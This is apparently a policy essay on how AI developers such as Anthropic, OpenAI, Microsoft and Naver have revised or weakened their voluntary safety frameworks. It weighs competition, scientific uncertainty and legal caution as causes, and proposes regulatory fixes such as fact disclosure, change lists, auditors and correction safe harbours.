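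Anthropic's policy commits more firmly to procedures than to results. All seven of its governance measures use the word "will", but in three of the four rows on its plans for dangerous capabilities, the company adds that it cannot guarantee the outcome. This caveat is honest if nobody knows how to guarantee the outcome, but it means the company could follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model without breaking its commitments.

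Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that the risk was high. It had also hoped that governments would act as models became more capable, and the US government had not. One company might also be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

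Critics accepted some of these reasons but objected to the broken promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was largely giving up on hard commitments, but that doing so openly showed more integrity than breaking them silently later. In comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky on the forum LessWrong, one reader recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to change course. Another wrote that people had made career decisions based on the pledge. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom, and that his earlier writing on if-then commitments had discussed escape clauses.

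A court would ask for the same specifics. An employee who sued for fraud would also have to prove that Anthropic never meant to keep the pledge. Anthropic's written right to revise the policy would help its defense, but less if a recruiter had told the employee that the pause was unconditional.

### Competition, uncertainty or legal advice?

Competition explains Anthropic's revision better than SB 53 does. The new promises explicitly depend on what rivals do, and Anthropic argues that if only the careful companies stop, the least careful will set the pace. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already added clauses in 2025 that let them take competitors' models into account. A company also has more reason to rewrite a limit when its models get close to reaching it. OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after its Astra model neared the company's critical cyber threshold.

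Scientific uncertainty justifies changing some clauses but not others. If a biology test no longer distinguishes a dangerous model from a safe one, a company should stop promising to rely on it. But that uncertainty does not explain why Microsoft now promises to discuss its framework half as often. Microsoft attributes that change to "regulatory obligations". The EU Code requires a yearly assessment, so Microsoft appears to have reduced a voluntary promise to the legal minimum.

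The way companies organise their documents also clearly shows legal caution. OpenAI wrote its May 2026 framework to meet "baseline legal requirements", put its legal department in charge of updates, and kept practices that go beyond those requirements in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic likewise published a separate compliance framework in December 2025 and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. A developer with separate documents can keep an ambitious promise in public while arguing that its duty to follow a framework covers only the compliance document. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how that argument could help a developer.

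Anthropic had already published its SB 53 compliance framework separately from its voluntary policy, which weakens the case that the law led it to drop its pledge. It could have kept the pledge in the voluntary policy and argued that the law's duty did not apply there. It may still have worried that a court would disagree, or that customers and investors would sue under older laws if it broke the pledge. Only its internal advice could show how much these worries mattered.

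Naver, a South Korean company, weakened or removed 11 of the 15 existing commitments that it materially changed when it revised its framework, although its models probably fall below the computing threshold in California's SB 53. This is only one company, but its revision suggests that developers can weaken their frameworks without pressure from that law.

### What would make vague claims less attractive?

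Legislators could require developers to disclose particular facts instead of describing their approach. A developer might have to state which version of the model outsiders tested, for how long, how many attacks they tried and how many worked. Developers could then no longer comply with a paragraph that contains no information, and readers could compare companies. A law requiring facts is also easier to defend under the First Amendment than one requiring predictions. It would not directly make anyone safer, because a developer could comply by reporting that outsiders tested nothing.

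A minimum standard would bind even a company that honestly reports doing nothing. If the law required an outside test of the version on sale, a developer could not avoid the test by writing "where appropriate". Such standards suit routine precautions, like keeping test logs, better than unsettled questions, like how to prove that a model is not deceptive. They can also lead careful companies to do only the minimum, as seems to have happened with Microsoft's six-monthly discussions.

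OpenAI has proposed a federal framework that would codify the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. If Congress copied the California wording, companies across the country could describe their "approach" as loosely as California's law allows.

An outside auditor can find out what a vague phrase means in practice. If a framework promises "appropriate" testing and the company tested one model in ten, the auditor's public report can give that number. But an auditor who checks only whether the company followed its framework may have to pass a company that promised almost nothing. Zhu adds that if a company weakens its framework without announcing it, an auditor who reads only the latest version will treat the weaker terms as the normal standard. Illinois could avoid this by telling auditors to compare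 each framework with the previous one.

Zhu would require developers to list every material change to a commitment and state whether it became stronger or weaker. A marked-up copy showing all the edits would satisfy his proposal, although readers would still have to work out which edits mattered. This takes little work for a company that already knows what it changed. A list would have made xAI's deletion of its limit obvious the day it happened, but would not have prevented it. Developers should also have to keep old versions online. Anthropic's compliance framework lists its earlier changes, but Zhu could not check them because the company had withdrawn the three earlier texts.

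Protecting developers that correct their errors would help most with factual statements. A developer that discovers a wrong figure in a system card might hesitate to correct it if doing so could lead to a lawsuit, and might publish fewer figures next time. The US Environmental Protection Agency waives the punitive part of its penalties for companies that find their own violations, report them within 21 days and fix them, subject to other conditions. A similar rule for AI developers could protect prompt and prominent corrections made before an investigation begins. It should exclude knowing falsehoods, since otherwise a company could publish a false result for a launch and correct it three weeks later without penalty. The rule would do little for promises, because a company that expects to break a promise can already change it.

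Penalising uninformative documents would be the most direct way to discourage vagueness, but "uninformative" is also vague, so a fined developer could object that it had no fair warning of how much detail was enough. A clearer test would be whether an outsider with access to the company's records could tell if it had kept each promise. Such an outsider could check a promise to "test each model for 30 days", but not a statement that the company "takes testing seriously".

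A regulator could apply that test without first imposing a fine. The US Securities and Exchange Commission must review each listed company's filings at least once every three years, and its staff can ask a company to explain or revise unclear passages. A state office could send back a vague framework in the same way and seek a penalty only if the company refused to clarify it. The office would need staff who understand the safety tests. It could also demand only a clear promise, not an ambitious one, so a company could comply by promising to test one model a year for one hour.
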